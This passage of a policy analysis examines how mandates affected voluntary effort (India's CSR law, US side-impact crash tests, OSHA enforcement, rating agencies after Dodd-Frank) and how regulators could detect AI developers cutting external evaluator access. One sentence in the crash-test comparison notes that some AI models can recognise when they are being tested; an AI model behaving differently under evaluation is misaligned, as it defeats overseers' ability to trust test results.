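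The government later tightened enforcement. In July 2019 the finance minister announced that breaking the rule would become a criminal offence, then reversed the decision five weeks later (Tantri 2023, *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*). Companies must now move unspent money for long-term projects into a special account within 30 days of the end of the financial year, so they can no longer keep the money by explaining the shortfall.

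A bill introduced in March 2026 would relax the law again. It would extend the 30 days to 90 and double the profit threshold, according to AZB & Partners' *Corporate Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026 Introduced* (2026). A parliamentary committee was still collecting views on it in June.

### Two companies under the law

Suppose two companies each make an average profit of 100 million rupees, so each must spend 2 million. One has been spending 3% of its profit and the other 0.5%.

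| Spending, in millions of rupees | Before the law | Only the low spender changes | Both move to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that spent 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Company that spent 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If the generous company cuts its spending to the minimum, the total still rises, but only a third as much as it would have without the cut. The total can fall if generous companies are common enough. With two of them for every low spender, it would drop from 6.5 million to 6 million.

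It isn't obvious why the generous company would cut back. In a simplified version of Dharmapala and Khanna's model, the value of a company under the law is

V = V₀ + B(x) − x − k

where V₀ is its value without social spending, x is the amount it spends, B(x) is what the resulting goodwill is worth, and k is the fixed cost of compliance, such as running the committee. The company raises x until the last rupee brings in just one rupee of goodwill. If that happens at 3 million, a minimum of 2 million does not change the best choice. Nor does k, because the company pays it whatever it spends. A controlling owner who cares about the cause may spend more than this, partly at the other shareholders' expense, but a minimum below the owner's chosen level makes no difference either.

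The generous company should therefore cut back only if the law changes something else that affects how much it chooses to spend. The law might make extra spending less valuable, make each rupee more costly to spend, or weaken the owner's wish to give.

### What happened to spending

India's securities regulator had made the 100 largest listed companies disclose their social spending a year before the law applied. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 profitable ones. Only ten had spent 2% or more, but they accounted for more than half of the total. In the law's first year these ten cut their combined spending from 16.4 billion rupees to 13 billion, while the other 45 raised theirs from 14.1 billion to 22.6 billion.

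The law covered all 55 companies, so there was no comparison group. The main rival explanation is that unusually high or low spenders tend to drift back towards the average even without a law. The average here was a little over 1% of profit, so drift should have led companies between 1% and 2% to cut their spending, but they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. Many companies also spent almost exactly 2% after the law, which drift cannot easily explain. But ten companies over two years are a small sample for a general estimate.

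In a wider comparison of nearly 4,000 firms, the law raised the share of covered firms with any social spending by about 33 percentage points relative to exempt firms. Some of the firms that appeared to start spending may have been doing so already, because most firms had not been required to report this spending before and Dharmapala and Khanna treated missing figures as zero.

In a later paper for the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Shivaram Rajgopal and Prasanna Tantri studied more high spenders over a longer period. They could also compare high spenders that the law covered with those below its thresholds.

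| | Dharmapala and Khanna | Rajgopal and Tantri |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One year before and one after | Five years before and five after |
| Firms that had spent more than 2% of profit | 2.7% to 2.2% | 10.8% to 3.6% |
| Firms that had spent less than 2% | 0.8% to 1.5% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
| Comparison for the high spenders | None | High spenders that the law did not cover |
| Total spending | Up 16% among 55 large firms | Up 82% |

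The fall from 10.8% to 3.6% is a cut of two-thirds, but the law did not cause all of it, because exempt high spenders also cut back sharply. Some companies may have counted as high spenders only because their profits were briefly low, and their percentages would then have fallen as profits recovered. Covered high spenders cut their spending by 7.87 million rupees more than exempt ones did, about 30% of the average before the law. This difference is a better estimate of the legal minimum's effect on firms above it, though an imperfect one, because the exempt firms were smaller and may have had other reasons to change.

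Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) says the law reduced total social spending. This is probably a mistake, since Tantri, who co-wrote the study, reports the 82% increase, and Dharmapala and Khanna also found a rise. Some of the 82% may reflect higher profits, but the newcomers evidently added more than the generous firms cut.

### Lost signal or saved money

Rajgopal and Tantri argue that the law made corporate giving a weaker signal. Before 2014, a company that gave generously showed customers and investors that it was decent and probably made good products. Giving showed less once every large company had to do it. One Indian executive said that giving used to build the firm's reputation but was now "just about legal compliance".

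Dharmapala and Khanna illustrate the idea with two kinds of company. Suppose good companies spend 4% of profit and bad ones spend nothing, so anyone can tell them apart. A law then makes the bad ones spend 2%. The good companies might have to spend 8% to stand out as clearly as before. If that costs more than the reputation is worth, they spend 2% like everyone else.

A desire to save money does not explain the timing well, because generous companies could have made the same cuts in any year before the law. They also do not seem to have kept the savings. According to Tantri, the high spenders increased their advertising by about 25%, roughly the amount they cut from social spending. They also published less about their social work, and what they published used fewer words that conveyed virtue or product quality. Their operating costs rose but their revenue did not, which suggests that advertising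 was a less effective way to win the same customers.

Dharmapala and Khanna found that the share of covered firms that advertised at all fell. This looks like the opposite result, but most of those firms had spent little or nothing on social causes before the law. If social spending and advertising both earn goodwill, a firm forced to spend more on social causes may advertise less, while a firm whose social spending no longer earns goodwill may advertise more. Both results fit the view that companies treat the two as substitutes.

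Other explanations could account for part of the cut. An earlier version of Rajgopal and Tantri's study, which reported a 67% fall, put more weight on managers losing their own motivation to do good, according to Columbia Business School. Companies may also have seen 2% as a respectable place to stop. Some may have been giving to head off a law, and that motive would have ended in 2014. Tantri adds that companies found it costly to separate the required part of a project from the voluntary part. Unlike k in the model, that cost can grow with spending.

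The legal definition of social spending may matter too. *Focus on Private Sector* (2015) warned that existing schemes that also benefited the company did not count under the law, so companies might drop them. A company could also have kept such a scheme but stopped reporting it as social spending, and the data would then show a cut even though nobody had lost anything. Comparing covered firms with exempt ones does not remove this problem, because only the covered firms had to apply the new definition.

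Signalling still explains the most, because it accounts for both the timing of the cuts and the shift to advertising. The 2026 bill could test this explanation further. If it passes, many companies with profits between 50 million and 100 million rupees will no longer have to spend anything. Those that only want to save money would then cut further, but those that want to signal goodwill might start to give generously again.

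### A crash test with one dummy

A minimum can also affect what kind of safety work a company does. In 1994 an American rule began requiring a minimum level of protection when one car hits another from the side. The test used a single dummy representing the average man of the mid-1960s, about 5 feet 8 inches tall and 170 pounds. Jane Wu studied how car makers responded, and UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard* summarises her results.

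Wu examined more than 29,000 real crashes between 1991 and 2007. After the rule, the risk of death fell by about 72% for people of roughly the dummy's size and by about 41% for everyone else. Cars improved in other ways over those years, so the rule may not account for all of either drop. But those other improvements should have helped people of all sizes, so the gap between the two groups is better evidence of how the test shaped car design.

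Wu then looked for differences between companies. She judged a company's commitment to safety by whether it had fixed known faults before the government ordered a recall, and its ability to test cars thoroughly by how often its patents from before 1994 cited research on measurement. She examined nearly 4,000 patents in all.

Companies with both traits cut deaths by about 54% across all crash victims. Companies with neither cut them by about 63% among people who matched the dummy, but Wu found no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. Companies without strong testing skills also tended to add steel reinforcement and thicker padding, which made a car about 39 pounds heavier, while those with better testing could justify the research cost of lighter materials.

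As far as these results show, the companies that responded narrowly to the crash test did not cut back on earlier protection. They made cars safer for some people and not measurably safer for others. The careful companies could still do better than their rivals because the test covered only one body type. India's law required the social spending that generous companies had used to stand out, which may explain why the two laws had different effects on the firms that had been doing the most.

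### Enforcement and safety staff in the 1970s

American workplace regulation offers some evidence that enforcement can increase companies' own safety efforts. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began inspecting workplaces in 1972. Pedersen (2000), in *Industrial Responses to Constrained OSHA Regulation*, compared surveys of several thousand workplaces from 1972–74 and 1981–83 and matched changes in their use of safety staff to almost 200,000 inspections of manufacturers.

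In industries where OSHA inspected and fined more, a growing share of plants employed safety professionals. Among plants with fewer than 200 workers, this held for all five of Pedersen's measures of enforcement, and each measure accounted for 27% to 36% of the variation between industries. Larger plants responded only to citations for serious violations and to bigger penalties, each of which accounted for just under half of the variation.

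In industries where serious citations and penalties were more common, larger plants also used outside consultants on industrial hygiene (the control of health hazards at work) less. They may have replaced outside advice with their own staff, although the staff they added were safety professionals, not hygienists.

These correlations compare whole industries, 17 for the small plants and ten for the large ones. Dangerous industries may have attracted more inspections and also hired more safety staff for unrelated reasons. Pedersen could not separate the effects of inspections, citations and fines, because they rose and fell together. He also used safety staff as a measure of self-regulation, but a company may hire a safety officer only to deal with inspectors. The study is therefore modest evidence against the idea that strict enforcement generally drives out voluntary effort, and it does not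 show what the new staff did.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Indian result should make regulators wary of requiring a service that careful AI developers use to distinguish themselves. METR's presence inside Anthropic sets the company apart partly because no law requires it. Once Illinois requires developers to hire auditors in 2028, customers will learn less from hearing that a developer is independently audited. But a developer can still stand out by the kind of access it gives evaluators and by whether it lets them publish freely, whereas an Indian company could stand out mainly by spending more. How much this helps depends on whether customers notice the difference.

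The 30% figure does not apply to AI developers. Unlike a safety service, a grant to a school does not find faults in a company's products or create evidence for a lawsuit, so the Indian studies do not measure a developer's own need to test or its fear of liability. Also, where the law leaves outside testing optional, there is no required minimum to which a developer could reduce its testing.

Evaluation quality is much harder to measure than 2% of profit. An Indian company knows exactly how much it must spend, and researchers can see whether it stopped at that amount. An AI developer could keep the same number of outside testers but give them less time or a less useful version of the model. A law that set a minimum number of testers or days would create a target like India's without ensuring good evaluations.

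India has trouble measuring quality even with a simple spending rule. In November 2026 its government proposed making independent impact assessments of social projects voluntary, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s draft CSR rules would change what counts as company spending* (2026). If the proposal takes effect, companies will still have to show that they spent the money, but not that it did any good.

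The crash-test study is closer to AI safety because it concerns the harm a company's own product can do. A developer that cares only about compliance could focus on the catastrophic risks named in California's law and neglect smaller harms, much as some car makers neglected people who did not match the dummy. Frontier developers mostly have the technical skill to test more widely, so their priorities probably matter more than their ability. Unlike cars, however, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

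Pedersen's findings on large plants raise a different concern for outside evaluators. If developers respond to strict enforcement by enlarging their own safety teams, they may use outsiders less, even as their total safety effort grows. Weak enforcement may not increase that effort at all, since the large plants did not respond to minor citations and California's fines may be too small to influence a large developer.

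## Credit rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

American credit rating agencies responded to a new law by stopping one use of their ratings altogether, whereas India's generous companies only reduced their giving. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, exposed the agencies to lawsuits if they let bond sellers quote their ratings in official sale documents. The agencies refused permission, and public sales of asset-backed bonds stopped for a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then told sellers that they could leave the ratings out, and it does not seem to have changed its position since. The agencies kept rating ordinary corporate bonds, but those ratings may have become less informative.

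### What the agencies provide

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings run from AAA down to D, which means default. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are "investment grade", and those rated BB+ or lower are "speculative grade". The seller of a bond usually pays for the rating, so credit rating is more commercial than most of the voluntary safety services that AI developers offer. But no law obliged an agency to rate a bond or to let the seller quote the rating.

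Ratings matter especially for *asset-backed securities*, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. Ford Motor Credit, for example, lends money to car buyers and sells bonds backed by their repayments. An investor can't easily examine thousands of car loans, so many of these sales go ahead only if the bond gets a certain rating. An SEC rule called Regulation AB required sellers to disclose any such condition in the sale documents, including each agency's name and the minimum rating.

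### How the law exposed the agencies

The liability came from the interaction of several rules, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out in *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011):

1. A company that sells bonds to the public files a registration statement with the SEC. If the statement relies on a named expert, such as an accountant or engineer, the company must file that expert's written consent.
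2. An expert who consents becomes liable under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 for misleading statements in the part they prepared or certified. Investors do not have to prove that the expert was careless. The expert has to prove that it took due care.
3. From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted the ratings of officially recognised agencies. A seller could quote a rating without the agency's consent, and the agency did not become liable as an expert.
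4. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act cancelled Rule 436(g) from 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act. A seller of asset-backed bonds now needed the agency's consent to make the disclosure that Regulation AB required.

A rating agency could avoid the new liability by withholding consent, but a seller whose deal depended on a rating still had to disclose the rating.

Congress wanted to hold the agencies responsible for their part in the financial crisis, in which many highly rated mortgage-backed bonds defaulted. The agencies had long argued that their ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment.

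In October 2009, the SEC asked for comments on repealing the exemption. It published 11 responses, including five from employees or consultants of the four main rating agencies. All five opposed repeal, and some suggested that the agencies would withhold consent or leave certain markets. Two lawyers advising Moody's wrote of "crushing liability". Large investors, including the Californian public pension fund CalPERS, supported repeal because they thought it would make the agencies more careful.

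### The refusal and the SEC's response

Moody's, S&P and the smaller agency DBRS published statements between 15 and 20 July, and Fitch published one on 23 July. American Banker's *Ford Motor Credit in $1B Bond Sale* reports that agencies forbade clients to include their ratings in the sale documents. The refusal derailed a $1.08 billion sale of bonds backed by Ford car loans, according to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. There were no public offerings of asset-backed bonds on 22 July, the day the repeal took effect.

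That evening SEC staff sent Ford a "no-action letter" saying they would not recommend enforcement if a seller left out the ratings. The relief was to last six months and covered every seller of asset-backed bonds, although Ford had asked only about its own bonds. Ford then went ahead with its sale.

Little business was lost. Meredith Cross, head of the responsible SEC division, noted in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that few companies were selling registered asset-backed bonds at the time. She described the six months as a transition period for sellers and agencies to adapt to the new requirement.

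On 23 November, two months before the relief was due to expire, the SEC (2010) extended it "pending further notice". Its staff explained that the rating agencies were still unwilling to consent and that nobody could sell registered asset-backed bonds without the extension. The staff also wanted time to finish the other rules that Dodd-Frank required. American Banker's *SEC Extends No-Action Letter on 436(G) Repeal* reports that the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, said the whole public market would otherwise have closed in late January.

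The staff reasoned that registration protects investors even if the agencies accept no liability. If registered sales had become impossible, sellers might have turned to private sales, where investors have fewer legal protections.

### Why the refusal worked

The corporate bond market shows how much the agencies' power depended on Regulation AB. Section 939G also applied to corporate bonds, and the agencies refused consent there too. But companies could sell these bonds without disclosing a rating. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, SEC staff also said that these companies could mention a rating without consent if they did so only to meet other disclosure requirements. Cross said that the corporate market had not been meaningfully affected.

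The agencies' refusal also worked because sellers had no practical alternative. All four main agencies withheld consent, and the market for ratings from agencies without official recognition was extremely small. Those agencies had never had the exemption, so a seller could in principle have found one that was used to the liability, but sellers could not have waited long enough for investors to accept its ratings.

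The four agencies did not need to coordinate, since each had its own reason to avoid lawsuits. An agency that consented alone could have won business from the others, but only it could have been sued. Once the SEC relieved sellers of the disclosure rule, an agency could gain very little by consenting.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office thought the SEC should have waited for the agencies to set a price for the new risk. "Calculating risk of loss is the business of the rating agencies," it wrote. As an invented example, suppose an agency had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay investors $300 million over a bond. The expected cost would be $300,000, and a seller raising $1 billion could afford to pay that on top of the agency's usual fee. But bonds tend to fail together in a crisis, so an agency might have to pay on hundreds of them at once. It would then need large reserves or insurance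 as well as higher fees.

The Attorney General's Office also suggested that the SEC could have recognised new agencies that were prepared to accept liability. Either alternative might have kept the market closed for some time, and the SEC preferred to reopen it the same day.

AI evaluation shares some features with credit rating. Few outside groups can test a frontier model thoroughly, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. If a state also made auditors liable for mistakes, and the few qualified ones refused the work, developers could not comply with the audit requirement. The state would then be under pressure to suspend it.

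### What the relief cost investors

The relief restored sales of asset-backed bonds by giving up the reform that had stopped them. By contrast, AISI could resume its testing without losing any legal protection once the White House dropped its objection.

Investors could still find the ratings, because SEC guidance allowed sellers to put them in documents outside the registration statement. But investors lost the right to sue a careless agency under section 11 over the kind of bonds whose ratings had failed most badly in the crisis. They could still sue for fraud, and another part of Dodd-Frank made that easier by letting them bring a claim if they showed that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. That is still much harder than a section 11 claim, in which the agency must prove that it was careful.

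The value of investors' lost right to sue the agencies is uncertain. The Attorney General's Office cited a standard legal work, according to which section 11 produced no substantial recovery in its first 30 years. The Office used this to argue that the agencies were exaggerating the danger of lawsuits, but the same history suggests that investors might have won little from the agencies. The threat of lawsuits could still have made the agencies more careful.

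The relief also left the law unclear. A no-action letter states what SEC staff intend to do. It does not change the law or prevent investors from suing, so a seller that leaves out the ratings may still be breaking Regulation AB. Ford told its shareholders that the SEC had granted relief by "allowing" it to omit the ratings. The Attorney General's Office considered this a misunderstanding of what such letters can do.

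The arrangement has nevertheless lasted more than 15 years. In January 2022, ten organisations and individuals asked the SEC to end it. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), which published their letter, said the arrangement contradicted the plain language of section 939G. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wants the opposite change. In *Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Disclosures* (2025), it asked the SEC to revise or remove the requirement to identify rating agencies, and said that sellers had not identified them since the repeal of Rule 436(g).

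SIFMA was responding to the *Concept Release* (2025), in which the SEC asked mainly about data on individual mortgages and the definition of an asset-backed security. *Trade Groups Press SEC for Relief From ABS Disclosures* (Ivey, 2026) reports that the SEC was still meeting industry groups in April 2026. Mondaq's *ABS Market Update* reports that in September the SEC began to let sellers submit draft documents confidentially but left their duties under Regulation AB unchanged. The relief and the rule that sellers are not following therefore both appear to remain in effect.

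### The quality of corporate bond ratings

An agency that fears lawsuits can also continue a service but do it worse. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) is the best-known study of this. It covers American corporate bonds, not asset-backed ones. The legal changes more relevant to its results were the easier fraud claims and the SEC's greater power to punish inaccurate ratings. Section 939G has little to do with the results, since the agencies had avoided it by refusing consent.

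These penalties could make ratings more accurate by giving agencies a reason to investigate more thoroughly. But investors sue over ratings that turn out too high, and hardly ever over ratings that turn out too low. Suppose an agency thinks a bond has a 2% chance of default. If it gives the bond an investment-grade rating and the bond defaults, lawsuits will cost it 50 units, so the expected cost is 1 unit. A speculative-grade rating would annoy the client and cost the agency 1.5 units, so it gives the higher rating. If a new law doubles the cost of lawsuits to 100 units, the expected cost of the higher rating rises to 2. The agency now gives the lower rating, although the bond is no more likely to default. Investors who know this will give less weight to downgrades, including those that reflect a higher risk of default.

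Dimitrov and colleagues examined 26,625 rating announcements between January 2006 and May 2012, of which 8,019 came after the Act. They left out financial companies and adjusted for differences in the borrowers' size, debts, profits and share prices. They also looked separately at industries where Fitch had few customers. Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully there, because they had more future business to lose.

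| After the Act | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price around a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% | 0.40%, down from 1.49% |
| Average fall in share price around a downgrade, relative to the market | 1.25%, down from 2.46% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

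An odds ratio of 1.19 is modest. It would raise a bond's chance of a speculative-grade rating from 50% to 54%. Investors' response to upgrades did not change significantly, which fits the idea that they had begun to discount downgrades in particular.

The result on false warnings is weaker than it looks. Dimitrov and colleagues count a false warning whenever a speculative-grade bond does not default within a year. Few such bonds default that quickly, so the measure is largely another count of low ratings. They got similar results with a two-year period and a lower cut-off, but default is uncommon even then. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so they could not test whether tougher ratings prevented the more dangerous mistake of rating a bond too high.

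The market's smaller reaction to downgrades is better evidence that ratings became less informative, because it does not depend on how one defines a mistake. The reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level for bond prices, but only at the 10% level for share prices.

It is harder to show that the Act caused these changes. Before any adjustment, average ratings improved after the Act, from about BB+ to BBB−, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%, as companies recovered from the recession. The finding that agencies became stricter therefore depends on how well the study adjusted for that recovery. Dimitrov and colleagues added controls for the wider economy and got similar results. They also checked the 2001 recession. Ratings became stricter then too, but not especially in industries where Fitch was weak, and the stock market's response to downgrades did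 not change significantly.

The agencies might have become stricter even without a new law, to repair the reputations that the crisis had badly damaged. That effect, too, would probably be largest where their reputations were most valuable, so the pattern across industries does not rule it out. The difference between industries was more than twice as large when the study counted from the Act's passage in July 2010 as when it counted from the first draft a year earlier. This is some evidence that the Act was responsible, but it applied to all the agencies, so there was no unregulated group for comparison.

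Later work partly qualifies this picture. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that after the Act, companies near the boundary between speculative and investment grade were less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch, for a new bond. If these companies had been shopping for a better rating, this is an improvement. But the third ratings that companies still obtained became less informative. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. They attribute this to fear of further downgrades. If so, stricter ratings affected companies' decisions as well as investors'.

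The rating agencies' refusal in July 2010 was obvious within a day, but researchers took years to measure the possible decline in the quality of ratings, which is still open to dispute. An AI evaluator could face the same one-sided risk if a law made it liable for clearing a dangerous model but not for warning about a safe one. It might keep testing every model but attach a serious warning to each, which would give a developer or regulator little help in deciding which models to hold back.

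## How regulators can detect a withdrawal and find its cause

Unlike the rating agencies' refusal, a gradual cut in evaluators' access to AI models might go unnoticed for years. To detect such a cut, a regulator needs a record of what the developer offered before the duty and a way to learn of changes. To tell whether the duty caused the cut, it also needs to compare the developer with others that the duty does not cover.

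### An inventory of existing services

The regulator should first list the voluntary services that developers already provide. It should do this before legislators pass the duty, not just before it takes effect, because companies may cut services in advance, as the signatories of Europe's disinformation code did. Where records exist, the list should also cover the previous few years. A list that covered only 2023 would have shown CrowdTangle as a working tool, but not that Meta had been scaling it back.

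Much of the information regulators need is confidential. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually give outside assessors non-public access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers must state in California's transparency reports how far outside evaluators took part, but they could comply without disclosing how many days the evaluators had or the contract terms.

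An entry for external evaluation might look like this (the developer and all the details are invented):

| Field | Entry for 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Service | Developer A lets outsiders test new models for hacking ability before release |
| Users | Two nonprofit evaluators |
| Scope | Final version of every major model, with safeguards on and off; no access to training data |
| Days of access | 20 working days per evaluator for each model |
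| Publication rights | Evaluators publish without approval, after giving the developer 30 days to fix faults |
| Staff | Three engineers, each for half their time |
| Budget | $900,000 a year, including computing credits |
| Legal status | Voluntary; contracts end in December 2028 |
| Evidence | Contracts, access logs, separate statements from both evaluators |

The contracts' end date matters because a service that stops on schedule may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the duty. The budget is probably the least reliable figure, since the same engineers do other work and the company decides how to divide the cost. For deeper evaluations, the scope could also cover the access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have, such as access to model internals, governance records and staff for interviews.

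The regulator could publish the users, days and publication rights in each inventory entry and keep the budget and contracts confidential. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement, in which developers would report commercially sensitive details of their models only to governments, but share information about risks with governments, other developers and independent experts.

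### Indicators of narrowing

Suppose a year later Developer A works with four evaluators instead of two but gives each of them 10 days instead of 20. The total is still 40 days, and the company can truthfully say it has doubled its number of outside evaluators. But if a thorough test takes 15 days, none of the four can finish one. The regulator should record the days given to each evaluator, and ask evaluators in advance how many days they need for a thorough test.

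Each kind of service can narrow in its own way:

| Service | Signs of narrowing | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Fewer days each; an early version instead of the final one; more redactions; longer waits before publication | Evaluators |
| Bug bounty | Lower rewards; fewer kinds of fault accepted; slower replies | Researchers who report faults |
| Safety framework | "Will" becomes "may"; a number becomes "appropriate" | Anyone who compares the versions |
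| Free safety tool | New licence exclusions; downloads blocked by location; no updates | Users |
| Data for researchers | Fewer applications accepted; only larger accounts included | Applicants, including rejected ones |
| Any of these | Staff moved to other work; smaller budget | The developer's employees |

None of these sources is fully reliable. Developers have the best records but little reason to volunteer bad news. Evaluators know how many days they got for testing, but they depend on the developer for their next contract. Apollo complained publicly about its access at OpenAI, but a smaller group might not have dared. Users can't report on people who never got access, and X rejected most of the researchers who applied for its data.

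A whistleblower may be the only source who knows why a company cut a voluntary safety service. But such cuts are usually legal, so a law that protects only employees who report illegal conduct would not help. The regulator can rely less on any one source by asking the developer and its evaluators the same questions separately and investigating where their answers differ.

Counts of what a service produces don't reliably show a withdrawal by themselves. The number of faults that evaluators find, like NCMEC's counts of abuse reports, can fall because they search less or because there is less to find. If the number falls while the evaluators' days of access stay the same, the model may have improved.

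The regulator should also decide beforehand what counts as a withdrawal. One reasonable rule would be to count it as a withdrawal if evaluators lose the right to publish or have less time than they said a full test requires. Otherwise, the developer and its critics can each pick the indicator that suits them.

### Notice before a service ends

Indicators reveal a cut to a safety service only after the developer has made it. A *notice-of-discontinuance* law requires a company to tell the regulator before it stops supplying something. Two such laws cover medical products, where a sudden end to supply can harm patients.

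The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1860* (2024) added Article 10a to the EU Medical Device Regulation so that authorities and hospitals could take precautions before a device ran out. The article has applied since 10 January 2025, according to the Luxembourg government's *Availability of MD and IVD*. Section 506C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Discontinuance or interruption in the production of life-saving drugs*, covers medicines.

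| | Article 10a (EU) | Section 506C (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices and diagnostic tests | Prescription drugs that sustain life, or that prevent or treat debilitating conditions |
| Trigger | The manufacturer expects to interrupt or end supply, for any reason, and can reasonably foresee serious harm or a risk of it | The manufacturer stops making the drug permanently, or an interruption is likely to cause a "meaningful disruption" in supply |
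| Normal notice | Six months | Six months |
| Shorter notice | Without undue delay, in exceptional circumstances | As soon as practicable if six months is impossible, and no later than five business days after the event |
| Who receives it | The national authority, and the distributors, hospitals and professionals that the manufacturer supplies directly | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which informs doctors' and patients' groups |
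| Exceptions | Custom-made devices | Radioactive drugs; routine maintenance and other minor interruptions that should end soon |

BVMed, a German industry association, reproduces the text of Article 10a, which includes the exception for custom-made devices. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the European rule on shorter notice, and the FDA's *Drug Shortages* page on noncompliance gives the American five-day limit.

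The American trigger would be easier to adapt to AI. Under section 506C, a disruption is "meaningful" if it cuts a manufacturer's supply by more than a negligible amount and affects its ability to fill orders. The manufacturer can judge this from its own production plans. Article 10a also requires a manufacturer to predict whether patients will be harmed, which depends, for example, on whether hospitals can find a substitute. Similarly, an AI developer knows that it is halving its evaluators' time, but not which faults they will miss as a result.

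European manufacturers have struggled to make this prediction. The lawyer Erik Vollebregt told an industry conference that companies were finding it hard to interpret the wording of Article 10a, and that some could not possibly assess every device separately (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Vagueness of Article 10a is cause for concern*). In April 2026 the European Commission added a decision tree for manufacturers to its guidance, covering stock levels, alternatives and the risk to patients.

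Section 506C has two other features worth copying. The manufacturer must give its reasons and say how long an interruption will last, so the notice is dated evidence of the cause. Giving notice also does not count as an admission that the product breaks the law, so reporting is less risky for the company.

An AI version would need an exception for emergencies. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations in July 2026 because of incidents in its own tests, and waiting six months could have put more outsiders at risk. It also had to obey the June export order immediately. In both cases, it could still have notified a regulator within five business days.

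Six months may also be the wrong period for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so evaluators could miss a model during a developer's notice period. For external evaluation, a better rule might require the notice period to include at least one more major release, which evaluators could test on the old terms. Six months may be too short for a tool that people have built into their own systems. Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle five months ahead, and the Canadian research group that relied on it still could not build a replacement in time.

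### How well firms comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from a similar European rule on medicines, which since 2019 has required companies to give two months' notice before interrupting or ending supply. *State of the European Union's early notification obligation for drug shortages* (Ravela, Airaksinen and Lyles, 2023) examines almost 19,000 notices in eight countries from 2020 to 2022.

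| Notices | At least 60 days ahead | On the day or later |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shortages, eight countries | 5.2% | 56% |
| Permanent withdrawals, three countries | 21.2% | 45.5% |
| Temporary shortages in Finland while late notices cost more | 20.0% | 24.9% |

Permanent withdrawals of medicines are the closest parallel to a developer ending a safety service, because companies usually plan them, but nearly four in five notices came late. True compliance was probably worse, since the study could not count companies that never gave notice. Longer required notice periods did not help. Germany and Belgium require six months' notice for many medicines, yet 85% of German notices and 93% of Belgian notices came on or after the day a shortage began.

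Ravela and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to delay giving notice, because an early warning sends customers to a competitor. Finland tried to offset this from June 2021, when its medicines agency began charging €70 for a notice given at least two months ahead and €1,000 for one given less than two weeks ahead. The share of notices that arrived on time rose from 3% to 20%, while the other countries showed no general improvement. The fees ended after a year, when Finland's Chancellor of Justice ruled that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis for punitive fees. Notices then began to arrive later again, which strengthens the case that the fees had worked.

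American compliance is harder to judge because the FDA does not give the share of notices that arrived on time, though it says compliance has improved. The FDA's *Drug Shortages CY 2025* reports that 167 manufacturers told the agency about 1,424 potential shortages in 2025. FDAnews' *FDA mandates six month notice for potential manufacturing stoppages* reports that notices rose from about ten a month to 60 after a presidential order and an interim rule in 2011.

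If a manufacturer fails to give notice, the FDA must send it a letter, and normally publishes the letter and any reply within 45 days. It has sent only 11 such letters since 2014, which could mean that nearly all manufacturers comply or that the FDA rarely finds out about those that don't. A missing document is easier to spot when it is due on a fixed date. *Drug Amount Reporting* (Gomez, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the FDA named more than 7,700 companies that had not filed a separate annual report on how much of each drug they made. An AI regulator could likewise ask developers to confirm, by a fixed date each year, that each service in the inventory still exists on the same terms.

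Notice does not stop a company from leaving. The FDA says it helped prevent 330 shortages in 2025, for example by speeding up reviews and finding other manufacturers. But drug discontinuations in the United States rose from 106 in 2024 to 170 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *US drug shortages have declined but now drag on*.

### Testing whether the duty was the cause

The usual way to compare covered and uncovered developers is *difference-in-differences*, which measures how much more one group changed than the other. Ravela and colleagues reasoned in much the same way when they compared Finland with other European countries. With invented figures for days of evaluator access, the calculation looks like this:

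| Mean days per model | Before the duty | After the duty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| Uncovered developers | 12 | 10 | −2 |

estimated effect = (14 − 20) − (10 − 12) = −4 days

Covered developers cut access by six days and uncovered ones by two, perhaps because everyone was releasing models faster. The estimated effect of the duty is therefore the difference, a cut of four days. The covered developers' higher starting point does not affect this estimate, but the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the duty.

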